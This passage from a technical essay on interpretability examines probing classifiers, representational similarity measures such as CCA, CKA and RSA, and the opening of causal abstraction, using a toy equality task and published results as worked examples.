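I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

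Here H(T) is our uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the representation. A probe's average error, measured in bits, cannot be lower than H(T | R) on the true distribution of data. A more accurate probe therefore gives a tighter estimate of H(T | R), and on this view there is no reason to prefer simple probes.

But processing a sentence S cannot add information about its labels T, so its representation R satisfies I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R). If every sentence has a distinct representation, we can also recover S from R, so I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S). The representation therefore contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence did, and we know this without training a probe. The assumption of distinct representations is mild, since there are only countably many sentences and the representation space is continuous. The network doesn't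 need to be trained either. In the equality task, an unrestricted probe can recover all four items from any layer that represents different inputs differently, and then compare the first two itself.

Unrestricted probes can still be informative, because some layers do merge inputs. If a network's last layer holds only the final answer, no probe can recover B1 from it, and we can infer from the failure that the information is gone. Real probes also have limited training data. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a language model that represents each word in its context, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In theory, BERT's representations contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's, but in six of eleven languages the estimate for BERT was lower, by up to 4.2% of the total uncertainty. Real probe scores therefore depend on how hard the information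 is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues end by calling for a proper definition of "ease of extraction".

### When can a linear probe fail?

Restricting ourselves to linear probes helps only if there are variables they can't recover. Suppose we give each representation a yes-or-no label. A linear probe can reproduce the labelling if a flat boundary (a line in the plane, a plane in three dimensions) separates the yes points from the no points. If the representations are the four corners of a square, a linear probe can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The exceptions are XOR and XNOR, which give adjacent corners different labels. If we lift one corner out of the plane, so that the points form a tetrahedron, a linear probe can reproduce all 16.

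In 1965 Thomas Cover published a general formula. It assumes that the points are in general position, which means no three on a line in the plane, no four on a plane in three dimensions, and so on. The number of labellings that a linear probe can reproduce is then

S(N, d) = 2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The square gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 and the tetrahedron gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16.

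We can derive the formula by adding one point at a time. Every labelling that worked before still works with at least one label for the new point. It works with both labels if the boundary can pass through the new point. Requiring this removes one degree of freedom, so S(N, d−1) of the old labellings work with both, and S(N+1, d) = S(N, d) + S(N, d−1). For example, three points in a plane allow all 8 labellings and three points on a line allow 6, so four points in a plane allow 8 + 6 = 14.

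Dividing by 2ᴺ gives the share of labellings that a linear probe can reproduce, which equals the chance of getting at most d heads in N−1 tosses of a fair coin. The share is 100% when N is at most d + 1, and half when N is 2(d + 1). The standard small version of BERT uses 768 numbers per token. If the tokens' vectors are in general position, a linear probe could therefore fit any labelling of 769 tokens, half of the labellings of 1,538, and fewer than one in 10,000 of the labellings of 1,700. If the dimension exceeds the number of points we check, every variable, not just B1, has a linear readout that is right on all of them.

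For example, a network could implement the lookup table for the equality task with one hidden neuron for each of the sixteen rows, each active only on that row's input. B1 is then the sum of the eight neurons for rows in which the first two items match. Each of the other 65,535 yes-or-no functions of the input is also the sum of its own set of neurons. A linear probe trained on all sixteen inputs would therefore find both B1 and B2, even though the network doesn't compare the items.

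Held-out inputs can expose this. If we train the probe on twelve of the inputs, the neurons for the other four are never active during training, so the probe can only guess on those four. In a network with a direction for B1, a probe trained the same way could be right on all four. But held-out data helps only if the probe can't succeed by memorising its training data. That condition may not hold in language, where most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences.

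### Separating the probe's work from the network's

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. They drew a random part-of-speech tag for each word in the vocabulary and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between accuracy on the real tags and on the random ones selectivity. They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

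| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe's gain of 0.1 points on the real task is easily explained by its much greater capacity to memorise. Dropout, then the most popular way to keep probes simple, did not reliably improve selectivity. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

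Pimentel and colleagues object that learning a language involves a good deal of memorising, so it is odd to penalise a probe for memorising well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a further difficulty. Its new kind of probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. The word's identity determines its random tag, and representations do contain that identity, so success on these tags doesn't come from the probe alone.

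Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it is. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block of labels without using a model. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. A label to which the probe gave probability p uses −log₂ p bits. After each block, they retrain the probe on everything sent so far. The full message is short if the probe learns the pattern from few examples. A second version of the method directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights.

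On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones, a modest difference. The description length, including the probe's weights, was 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. On the input layer below, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their description length was still greater (267 kilobits against 163). Description length separated the two tasks where accuracy had not, without any tuning of the probe's size.

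It also makes the equivalence class smaller. If we shrink the direction that carries B1 by a factor of a thousand, the best linear accuracy stays the same, but the probe may need more data or larger weights to reach it, so the code can get longer. We must decide whether this difference matters for the claim. The length also depends on which weights we give short descriptions.

This dependence is one reason why *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) avoids choosing a single probe. It trains many, plots their accuracy against their complexity, and keeps each probe for which no other is both simpler and more accurate. A larger area under the resulting curve means that a representation gives better accuracy across the range of complexity. On part-of-speech labelling, the simplest probes did worse with BERT than with a representation that only identifies the word. This seemingly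 absurd result arose because the task is too easy, since a dictionary of each word's most common tag is right 86% of the time in English. The paper therefore turns to full dependency parsing, where the probe must predict which word each word depends on. On this task, the area for English was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random word vectors.

None of these methods gives a reason to prefer one kind of probe because of how the network itself works. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, supply one: the probe should have the same form as the component that reads the representation. They replace mutual information with

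I_𝒱(R → T) = H_𝒱(T) − H_𝒱(T | R),

where H_𝒱 is the lowest average error, in bits, that any probe in the family 𝒱 can achieve. (The same quantity can serve to compare two networks, as Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, show.) With a probe shaped like one attention head, they extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits of information about the syntax tree of an English sentence from BERT, and far less from an untrained copy.

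This family is the most defensible for an implementation claim, because it tests whether the next step could run directly on the values as the network stores them. Even so, a successful probe shows only what a head could extract. None of BERT's own heads computed attention weights that closely resembled a syntax tree, although several heads might capture the syntax together.

### How researchers validate probes now

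These proposals date from 2019 to 2022, and none became the standard. Recent papers such as *Why2Speak* (2026) and *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) still use shuffled or random labels. *Causal Tongue-Tie* includes a check for probes that succeed only because the representation has so many dimensions. But researchers increasingly ask what the same probe would find without the trained network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a significance test. The test runs the full analysis on many copies of the network with random weights and counts how often they match or beat the trained one. At every layer of a trained BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than chance, but not significantly better than probes on 100 random copies. For parts of speech, the difference was significant only in the middle layers. Layers that fail the test may still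 contain the information, because much of it is already in the word vectors at the input and survives a pass through random layers.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each score with a floor, which is what a model can predict from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, which is what the full input allows. The useful number is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

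This comparison gives mixed results for well-known findings. Researchers had reported that Llama-2 represents the locations of places. For places around the world, the probes cover 63–77% of the gap above a floor based on the spelling of the names. Within New York City, they scored 0.22 and 0.36, but spelling alone gives 0.33, so these scores don't show that the model has a map of the city. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status scored 0.94–0.98, but a simple classifier given the conversation scored 0.92–0.98. Probes for whether a statement is true did better. After training on comparisons of numbers, they scored 0.97 on translations from Spanish, where the text-based floor was at chance.

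Garg's most instructive case for the choice of equivalence class is Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty scored 0.74, below the 0.80 achievable by remembering who placed each disc and ignoring later flips. A linear probe for whether each square was "mine", "theirs" or empty, relative to the player to move, scored 0.99 against a baseline of 0.81. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, so the two are equivalent for an unrestricted probe. But the conversion is an XNOR (a disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if neither is true), which a linear probe can't compute. Restricting the probes to linear ones therefore showed which of the two descriptions is easy to read from the network.

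Researchers also commonly check whether a probe transfers to new kinds of data. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trains probes on one grammatical phenomenon, tests them on others, and counts a probe as successful only if it significantly beats a null distribution. Passing this test makes it less likely that the probe succeeds by memorising words, but it can't show whether the network uses what the probe finds.

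### From information that is present to information that is used

Suppose we add a neuron that computes B1 perfectly to a network, and set all the neuron's outgoing weights to zero. A probe would find B1 with 100% accuracy, but the neuron has no effect on what the network does.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test whether a network uses a property by removing information about it. They train a linear classifier for the property, delete the directions it relies on from every representation, and train another classifier on what is left. For a single direction w of length 1, deletion replaces a representation h with h − (h·w)w. They repeat the process until no linear classifier does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label, and then measure how well the network performs its original task. Deleting any directions may hurt performance, so they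 also delete the same number of random directions as a control. As a second control, they give the network the correct labels for the property and retrain its final step to see whether performance recovers.

In BERT, a probe predicted with 85.1% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer. Deleting this information from the final layer changed word-prediction accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.2%, though earlier layers may already have used it. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while random deletions reduced it only to 89.7%. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had no significant correlation with how much deleting the property affected word prediction.

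The deletion method was cruder than it looked. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments. The original method removed hundreds of directions, and for two of the properties random deletions did even more damage than the targeted ones. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per label, pointing from the average of all other representations to the average for that label. Word prediction started at 94.1% and fell to:

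| Information deleted | Original method | Random directions, same number | Mean projection | Random directions, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

The more precise deletions support the original conclusion that BERT uses grammatical information to predict words, but the effects are much smaller. For coarse parts of speech, the loss is about 7 points, compared with 32 in the 2020 study.

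Deletion can also miss information that a network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which a network copies its input X into two neurons and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. Deleting one copy doesn't change the output, because the other is enough. When deleting directions hurts performance, we learn that the output depends on them, but not how.

Many recent papers therefore follow a probe with an intervention that changes a value instead of erasing it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) pushes representations along the direction that distinguishes one language from another, and compares the effect with that of random pushes of the same size. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) pushes along its probe's directions and finds that pushes in the middle layers affect the model's predictions most. A claim that a network implements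 an algorithm requires a more exact result. In the three-gate circuit, switching B1 must flip the answer on every input, whatever the value of B2, and we can check this only by switching B1.

Without an intervention, a probe on the equality task can show at most that training has made B1 decodable by a given type of probe at a certain layer. No linear readout of the raw binary items can get B1 right more than 75% of the time. If a linear probe on the trained network gets it right on every unseen combination of items, and probes on untrained copies fall short, we have good evidence that the trained network itself compares the first two items. The network could still compute both B1 and B2 but produce its answer some other way. A failed probe can be more conclusive. If a linear probe with ample data can't recover B1 from a layer, then no single direction in that layer holds B1.

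## Do similar representations mean the same algorithm?

We have to guess that a network might use B1 before we can train a probe for it, but similarity measures don't require such a guess. We run two networks on the same inputs, record the activations of one layer in each, and compute a single number for how similar they are. A high number does not by itself show that the networks work in the same way, or that an explanation of one also explains the other.

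### What each measure ignores

X is the matrix of the first network's activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and Y is the corresponding matrix for the second network. We subtract the mean from each column, so adding a constant to a neuron's activations doesn't change the matrix. ‖X‖² is the sum of the squares of X's entries.

Linear regression predicts X from Y and reports the share of X's variance that the best prediction explains:

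R² = 1 − min ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖², where the minimum is over all matrices B.

As with a linear probe, replacing Y with YM for an invertible matrix M doesn't change R². Stretching one direction of X changes R², because that direction then accounts for more of X's variance.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two networks alike. It replaces X with a matrix Q_X whose columns span the same space but are uncorrelated and have length 1, does the same for Y, and computes

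R²_CCA = ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖² / p, where p is the number of neurons in the smaller layer.

This is the average squared correlation between matched pairs of directions, one from each network. It ignores every invertible linear map of either layer.

The Procrustes distance allows only rotations and reflections R:

d² = min ‖Y − XR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*.

Here ‖XᵀY‖\* is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, the factors by which it stretches space along perpendicular directions. If we first divide X by ‖X‖ and Y by ‖Y‖, the distance also doesn't depend on overall scale.

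Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) ignores rotations, reflections and overall scale too:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

We can also compute CKA from the representational similarity matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which each list the dot product between the representations of every pair of inputs. CKA measures how well the two matrices agree.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares networks by the distances between their representations of pairs of inputs. Its rank-correlation form ranks the distances within each network and correlates the two rankings, so it ignores any increasing transformation of the distances and treats them as an ordinal scale in Stevens's sense. But a monotone recoding of a variable can change the order of the distances, and so affect the result. If a neuron takes the values 0, 2 and 3 on three inputs, the first gap is larger than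 the second. Cubing the values gives 0, 8 and 27, which makes the second gap larger.

A measure can't distinguish representations that differ only by a transformation it ignores. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that it should ignore exactly the transformations under which we consider representations equivalent. The equality task shows how much this choice matters. We use one input for each combination of B1 and B2, and write +1 for "same" and −1 for "different", so the answer C is B1 × B2. One network holds 3B1 and B2 on two neurons. We compare it with a second network that holds the same variables at different scales, B1 and 3B2, and a third that holds 3B1 and C, the two quantities in Geiger, Harding and Icard's disputed circuit.

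| Measure | Transformations it ignores | (3B1, B2) and (B1, 3B2) | (3B1, B2) and (3B1, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression R², predicting (3B1, B2) | invertible linear maps of the predictor | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| CCA | invertible linear maps of both | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Procrustes d², scaled (0 = identical) | rotations, reflections, overall scale | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Linear CKA | rotations, reflections, overall scale | 0.22 | 0.99 |
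| RSA, rank correlation | rotations, reflections, increasing functions of the distances | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the first pair, the diagonal entries are 12 and 12 in YᵀX, 36 and 4 in XᵀX, and 4 and 36 in YᵀY, and all other entries are zero. CKA is therefore (12² + 12²)/(36² + 4²) = 288/1312, about 0.22. For the second pair it is 36²/1312, about 0.99.

CCA and CKA thus lead to opposite conclusions. CCA's conclusion is better here, because the networks in the first pair hold the same two variables and the next weight matrix can undo the difference in scale. CKA is barely affected by one network holding C where another holds B2, because that neuron accounts for only a tenth of the variance.

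Measures that ignore the same transformations can still disagree, because the transformations determine only which representations count as identical, not how to rank the rest. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor et al., 2023) compared the last layers of eleven open language models using four measures that all ignore rotations, reflections and overall scale. The average rank correlation between the measures' results was 0.35 on commonsense puzzles and 0.65 on programming problems. Falcon stood out as unusual under two of the measures, while GPT-J and OPT stood out more under the other two.

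### Why linear invariance can ignore too much

CCA did well in the example partly because there were more inputs than neurons. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) object to such measures when inputs are few, and they prove the theorem behind this objection in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Suppose X and Y each have n rows (inputs) and p columns (neurons), with p at least n, and both have rank n, so that no row is a linear combination of the others. If a measure s ignores invertible linear maps of its first argument, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

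To prove this, we extend X to an invertible p × p matrix X′ by adding p − n rows, and extend Y to an invertible Y′ in the same way. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation are XA = Y, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

A trained network and a random one would then be equally similar to any third network. Subtracting the column means lowers the number of neurons needed for this by one. With our four inputs, CCA would equal 1 for any two networks that each have three linearly independent neurons.

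Kornblith and colleagues also tested the measures on trained networks. They trained ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer architecture from different starting weights and, for each layer of one network, looked for the most similar layer of another. With linear CKA, this was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for regression and 10.6% for CCA. The gap was much smaller for transformers, where CCA scored between 88% and 95% depending on where in the layer they took the activations, and linear CKA between 74% and 96%. The test relies on the assumption that corresponding layers do the same work. The results are good evidence that CKA can identify corresponding layers, but weaker evidence that corresponding layers with a high score compute the same quantities.

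Kornblith and colleagues also reject mutual information, which ignores all bijections and so has the same weakness as an unrestricted probe.

### When equal outputs force a linear relation

There is also a good argument for ignoring invertible linear maps, at least in a network's last layer. Many classifiers and language models give each possible output y a score f(x)·g(y), where f(x) is the last layer's representation of the input and g(y) is a vector of weights for that output. They turn the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The total cancels when we compare two outputs:

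log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

Suppose a second network, with f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities, and both representations have M dimensions. Choose M outputs for which the differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, and make these differences the columns of a matrix L. Make L′ from the same outputs in the second network. The left-hand side is the same for both networks, so, writing the representations as columns,

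Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and therefore f(x) = A f′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

The same A works for every input. If the representations f(x) span all M dimensions, A must be invertible, because a lower-rank matrix could not produce them all. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves this for a broad family of models, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) gives a unified version. Behaviour alone therefore determines the last layer only up to an invertible linear map, so CKA can detect differences there that don't affect any output.

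The theorem requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. A language model with tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand dimensions has enough, but a network for the equality task has only two, which is enough to determine one dimension. The probabilities must also match exactly. Suppose one network's log-odds for the right answer are 20 and 40 on two inputs, and another's are 40 and 20. All four probabilities exceed 0.99999999, but the first network's log-odds can't be multiplied by a single factor to get the second's.

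*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out another limit. Results of this kind relate two learned representations to each other, not to the true variables behind the data. These results also weaken the evidence that last layers can provide about algorithms. If one network memorises its answers and another computes them, but both give identical probabilities and meet the theorem's conditions, their last layers are still linearly related. A perfect CCA score at the last layer is therefore compatible with any pair of algorithms that produce the same outputs.

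### Similarity relative to a reader

Almudévar and Ortega make the choice of transformations explicit by defining similarity in terms of usable information, the information that a given family 𝒱 of predictors can extract. Two representations Z₁ and Z₂ are functionally similar for a task Y if neither adds anything usable to the other:

I_𝒱(Z₂ → Y | Z₁) = I_𝒱(Z₁ → Y | Z₂) = 0.

They estimate these quantities by stitching, which means training a small map to connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of another. If the combined network makes larger errors than the second network did with its own early layers, the difference is the usable information that the first representation lacks. They stitch the networks in both directions, score each direction by dividing the combined network's accuracy by the original network's, and take the lower score.

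Stitching should be tested in both directions. A layer's input can always replace its output, because the layer itself can serve as the stitcher, but the output may have lost information that was in the input. Suppose we stitch the disputed circuit's values B1 and C into the last gate of the three-gate circuit, which computes the XNOR of its inputs. The stitcher can send the gate a constant 1 and C. Since XNOR(1, C) = C, the answer is always right, although the gate never received B2. In the other direction, the stitcher has to compute C as the XNOR of B1 and B2, so the score is 0.75 with linear stitchers and 1 with non-linear ones, the same as for probes.

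Almudévar and Ortega also show that similarity on a task carries over to any coarser task. If two representations are equally good for naming the breed of a dog, they are equally good for telling dogs from cats. The most demanding task is reconstructing the whole input, and similarity on that task implies similarity on every deterministic task. Similarity on a coarser task does not imply similarity on a finer one, since two networks may discard different details that are irrelevant to the coarser task. To test by stitching whether networks share an algorithm's intermediate variables, we would have to make those variables, B1 and B2, the task, because they are neither the input nor the answer.

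### The same function with different geometry

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) examines which representations are compatible with a given function in the simplest case, a linear network with one hidden layer, y = xW₁W₂. We can replace W₁ with W₁M and W₂ with M⁻¹W₂ without changing the output. The hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that the task doesn't need, as long as W₂ cancels them. Together, these freedoms allow the hidden representations to have almost any geometry. For a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy, the paper shows a perfect solution in which the items' hidden representations form the shape of an elephant. CCA is unaffected by M, but the irrelevant content can still affect it.

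The perfect solutions with the smallest weights have hidden representations that differ only by rotations and reflections, so they all have the same similarity matrix, which reflects the task. Braun and colleagues find that a network must use such task-specific representations to be robust to noise in its weights, but not to be robust to noise in its inputs or to have low error on new data.

Networks that compute the same function can differ in how much noise in their weights affects their output. Suppose a network has two layers with one weight each, and w₁w₂ = 1. If we add independent noise of variance σ² to each weight, the average squared error for input x is about σ²(w₁² + w₂²)x². This is 2σ²x² when both weights are 1, but about 100σ²x² when they are 10 and 0.1. Two trained networks may therefore have a high CKA score because training favoured small or robust weights in both. This similarity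 is real, but the networks could have computed the same function without it.

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes a kind of equivalence that none of the measures in the table takes into account. In its leading example, the input is a direction on a circle, and four ReLU neurons respond to it. Their preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, with the first at an angle φ. A neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. A linear readout recovers the input exactly for any φ, because opposite neurons hold the positive and negative parts of the same coordinate.

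Suppose the inputs are at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If φ is 0, each input activates a different neuron, so the dot product between the representations of neighbouring inputs is 0. If φ is 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons at 0.71. Neighbouring inputs share one active neuron, so their dot product is 0.5. Linear CKA between the two codes on these four inputs is only 0.82.

Even if we allow all linear maps, none turns the 45-degree code into the other code. In the 45-degree code, the representations of 0 and 180 degrees have the same sum as those of 90 and 270 degrees. Any linear map would preserve this equality, but it doesn't hold in the other code.

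Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove more generally that if the inputs have a symmetry that the task respects, applying that symmetry to both the encoding and the readout leaves the expected error unchanged. The similarity matrix stays the same only if the symmetry acts on the representations as a rotation or reflection.

They also trained 1,000 autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on rotated copies of a single handwritten character. The CKA between two networks fell steadily as the difference between their angles φ grew (correlation −0.91), but a network's angle had no clear relation to its error.

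The effect shrinks when many neurons with broad responses cover the circle. A normalised entry of the similarity matrix varies between the most and least favourable φ by 0.5 with four neurons, but by less than 0.001 with a hundred. Training can bring the effect back by reducing the number of active neurons. In some networks with 15 neurons, a penalty on activity silenced all but four.

Whether the two codes implement the same algorithm depends on which variables the claimed algorithm has. If it has a single variable, the direction of the input, both codes implement it. If it has separate variables for east–west and north–south, the code with φ = 0 gives each variable its own pair of neurons, while the 45-degree code mixes them. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth accept that researchers may want to detect this difference. Researchers who want to ignore it have to know the symmetry in advance,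 because the symmetry transforms the inputs and need not correspond to a linear map of the activations.

### Similar geometry with different functions

High similarity can also mislead. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained to report two features of a string of bits, one a simple linear function of the bits and the other highly non-linear. The networks learned both perfectly, and the last step for each was a linear classification. Yet the linear feature explained more than 50% of the variance in the layer before that step, while the non-linear feature explained only about 5%.

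CKA and RSA depend heavily on the directions with the most variance. In an RSA comparison, networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature therefore looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. The comparison missed that the two-feature networks had also learned the hard feature, much as CKA missed the difference between B2 and C.

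Part of the bias arises because networks tend to learn easy features first. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. Another part comes from the hard features themselves. A network can compute XOR using different sets of intermediate boundaries, which discard different information, so no map, linear or not, fully converts one set of intermediate values into another. Networks trained only on the hard feature were not especially similar even to each other. Lampinen and colleagues present this as a warning about similarity measures, since the networks compute the same function. But for a claim about algorithms, the low similarity scores may be partly correct, because networks that draw different boundaries have different intermediate variables.

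Their extreme case is homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. The computation is exact, but the patterns in the encrypted values reveal little about what is being computed.

### Comparing sets of implementations

Sun and Toneva are more optimistic about representational similarity. A network can have several valid explanations, as Méloux and colleagues found, so they don't rest the comparison on a single pair of networks. Since they count interpretations as equivalent when the same networks implement both, they measure how far apart two interpretations are by the distance between the two sets of implementations. Their procedure, Congruity, estimates whether two networks share an interpretation without anyone having to say what it is:

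1. Make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour.
2. Draw two variants of the first network, a and a\*, and two of the second, b and b\*.
3. Check whether a is closer to a\* than to b, and whether b is closer to b\* than to a.
4. Repeat many times. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of draws in which the answers are yes, congruity is 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

If all the variants come from the same set, each answer is yes about half the time, and congruity is 1. If every network is closer to its own variants, each answer is always yes, and congruity is 0. The distance between two representations is the error of the best linear map from one to the other, measured in whichever direction gives the larger error. The formal definition allows only maps that don't lengthen any vector, so rotating a representation doesn't change the distance, but stretching it can.

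The first test uses a task with known answers, which is to decide whether a list of ten numbers from 1 to 10 contains each number exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for it. Four begin by sorting the list, and one of these then checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates. One of them replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any two counts are equal.

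They compiled each algorithm into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it, with two to six layers and 32 to 2,048 dimensions. Every variant was at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms and 0.01 between that group and the other two algorithms. Since all 600 networks do the same task, and the variants of each algorithm differ widely in size, these results are good evidence that representations can carry information about the algorithm.

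The second test uses language models. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this task and that Pythia models use a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with outputs from a sentence with the names swapped. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them.

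This agrees with the earlier studies. But models in the same family also share their architecture and much of their training, which could make their representations similar whatever circuits they use. A stronger test would include two models from the same family with different circuits, or two from different families with the same circuit. Some pairs of models from different families had unexpectedly high scores, which Sun and Toneva explain only tentatively.

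Congruity scores are hard to compare across tasks. In a third test, the baseline was the congruity between GPT-2 predicting ordinary text and GPT-2 naming parts of speech. It was 0.48, which is higher than the average congruity between two sorting algorithms.

Congruity also depends on how much the variants differ. If they barely differ from the original, each network will be closer to its own variants than to any other network, and congruity will be 0 even for two networks with the same algorithm. Congruity can also be too high. If the first network's variants are nearly identical and the second's are spread widely around them, a is always closer to a\*, and b is always closer to a than to b\*. Then p₁ is 1, p₂ is 0, and congruity is 1, although the two sets are different. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would reveal this. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the changes used to make variants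 determine the level at which Congruity compares interpretations, so the analyst still has to choose an equivalence class.

Sun and Toneva support the procedure with two bounds on the distance between interpretations, d_interp, in terms of the distance between representations, d_repr:

d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d_repr + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

d_interp ≥ (d_repr − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (λ + 1)

Here κ₁ and κ₂ are the largest distances between any two implementations of the same interpretation, ω measures how much the representations leave out about the circuit, and Δ is the difference between the networks' outputs. λ limits how much a change in the circuit can change the representation. δ₁ and δ₂ limit how far each layer can be from a linear recoding of the network's output.

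The lower bound is uninformative. One of the paper's lemmas proves, from the same conditions on the representations and outputs, that d_repr is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. The numerator is therefore never positive, so the bound is at most zero, and any distance satisfies it.

The upper bound is informative, but it is small only if κ₁, κ₂, δ₁ and δ₂ are all small. Allowing more alignments makes κ₁ and κ₂ larger, and Sun and Toneva show that with no restriction on alignments, equivalence means only having the same outputs.

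Small values of δ₁ and δ₂ are also a strong requirement, because a linear map must be able to reconstruct each layer from the output. This may be roughly possible late in a language model, whose output is a long list of scores. It fails for the layer of the three-gate circuit that holds B1 and B2, because the output C is uncorrelated with both and a linear prediction from C is no better than a constant. Where every layer is nearly a linear recoding of the output, two networks with the same outputs will have similar representations even if they compute those outputs differently.

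The evidence for Congruity therefore comes mainly from the experiments, especially those on the six hand-written algorithms. In those experiments, Sun and Toneva knew which networks shared an algorithm because they had trained each variant to respond to interchange interventions as the compiled program did.

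## What does causal abstraction test?

The interchange interventions that Sun and Toneva used in training come from causal abstraction, a theory that treats a network and an algorithm as two systems of causes and effects. The algorithm correctly describes the network if changing a value in the algorithm and making the matching change in the network always lead to matching results. Probes and similarity measures record only what a network does on ordinary inputs, while causal abstraction also covers what it would do if some of its internal values were different.

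### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values, and a rule for each variable, called its mechanism, that computes its value from those of other variables. In symbols,

M = (V, F),

where V is the set of variables and F contains a mechanism F_X for each variable X. The three-gate circuit has seven variables (A1 to A4, B1, B2 and C), and the mechanism for B1 is XNOR(A1, A2). A neural network is also a causal model, with one variable per neuron and the weights and ReLUs as mechanisms. Run(M) is the list of values that all the variables take when we compute them in order.

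A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. We write M_i for the model after intervention i. If we set B2 to 1, B2 no longer depends on A3 and A4, but C still depends on B2. Giving the circuit an input is a hard intervention on A1 through A4.

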